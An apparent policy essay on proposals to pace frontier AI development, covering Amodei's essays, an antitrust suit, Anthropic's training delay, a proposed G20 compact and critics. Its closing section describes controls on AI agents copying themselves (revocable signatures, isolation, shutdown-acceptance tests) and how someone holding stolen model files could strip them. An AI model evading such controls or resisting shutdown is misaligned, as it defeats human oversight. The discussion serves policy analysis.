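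In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He considers the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

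Better verification greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter violations. Suppose a company saves 90 days by skipping a compulsory wait. If inspectors detect this half the time, the penalty must delay the company's next release by more than 180 days. If evaluators inside the company raise the chance of detection to 90%, a delay of just over 100 days is enough.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Within a week, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued those three companies and Anthropic. They argue that rivals harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition would require (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss certain safety matters. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied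 that companies needn't wait for one before starting work.

The suit raises a real problem, because an agreement to slow down for safety has the same structure as a cartel. In both, competitors gain slack by restraining each other, which may leave customers worse off. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law would avoid the cartel problem and, unlike most private agreements, could penalize companies that never agreed to it.

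In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined such a law in November. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set a speed limit to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and pace the development of the most advanced models more generally. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

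Anthropic has also taken steps alone. It delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Its CEO, Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals.

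The size of Anthropic's lead helps explain the shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Suppose a company is three months ahead and loses a full day of progress for each day it waits. It could wait 14 days six times before a rival that never waited caught up, but a single 90-day wait would use up nearly all of its lead. The six-week delay would use up nearly half. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the company can do other useful work while it waits, but they still show why a company acting alone would choose a much shorter wait than the one it would like every company to observe.

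On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks would make it easier to detect dangerous behaviour, but governments would still need to agree on how to respond when a country or company breaks the rules.

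### Doubts about who sets the pace

Critics question whether the companies should write these rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also called for a pause earlier, days after confidentially filing for that sale. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the suspicion that such warnings are a business strategy.

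A company's motives are a reason to look closely at whom a rule burdens, though they don't settle whether the rule is good. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader and lets others catch up. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators are much easier for a rich company to afford than for a newcomer. A law with both kinds of rule could therefore help or harm Anthropic, depending on the details.

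Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He accepts that this works best if the company leads the field, which also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up rivals. If he is right, companies could copy the industry's best practices and still not be safe.

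Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states set stricter rules and should not reduce companies' liability for harm. He adds that liability alone is not enough, partly because a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore too weak to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more.

The political obstacles are also considerable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as "chilly". An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict exports that would help it catch up. This would use the American lead as a source of slack, so it would work only while the lead lasted.

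### Controlling how AI systems copy themselves

Another approach restricts copying, as a body restricts cell division. Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful AI agents be required to meet fixed conditions before release. An agent could not rent cloud computers on its own or start new copies without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. The agent would run in an isolated environment, with independent records of its riskiest actions. Developers would test beforehand whether it still accepted being shut down in unfamiliar situations.

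These conditions would help developers keep deciding which systems multiply, as breeders do. They have an advantage over a general slowdown, because a company could keep improving its models as long as it controlled the copies. They would also make it easier to remove a harmful variant before it had many descendants.

But the controls work only where somebody applies them. A person who has downloaded or stolen a model's files can remove the signature check, switch off the record-keeping and run as many copies as they can afford. Regulators could respond by monitoring large data centres, since a system needs computers to multiply. As smaller computers became able to run dangerous systems, regulators would have to monitor more of them, which would require much of the power that makes a singleton dangerous.
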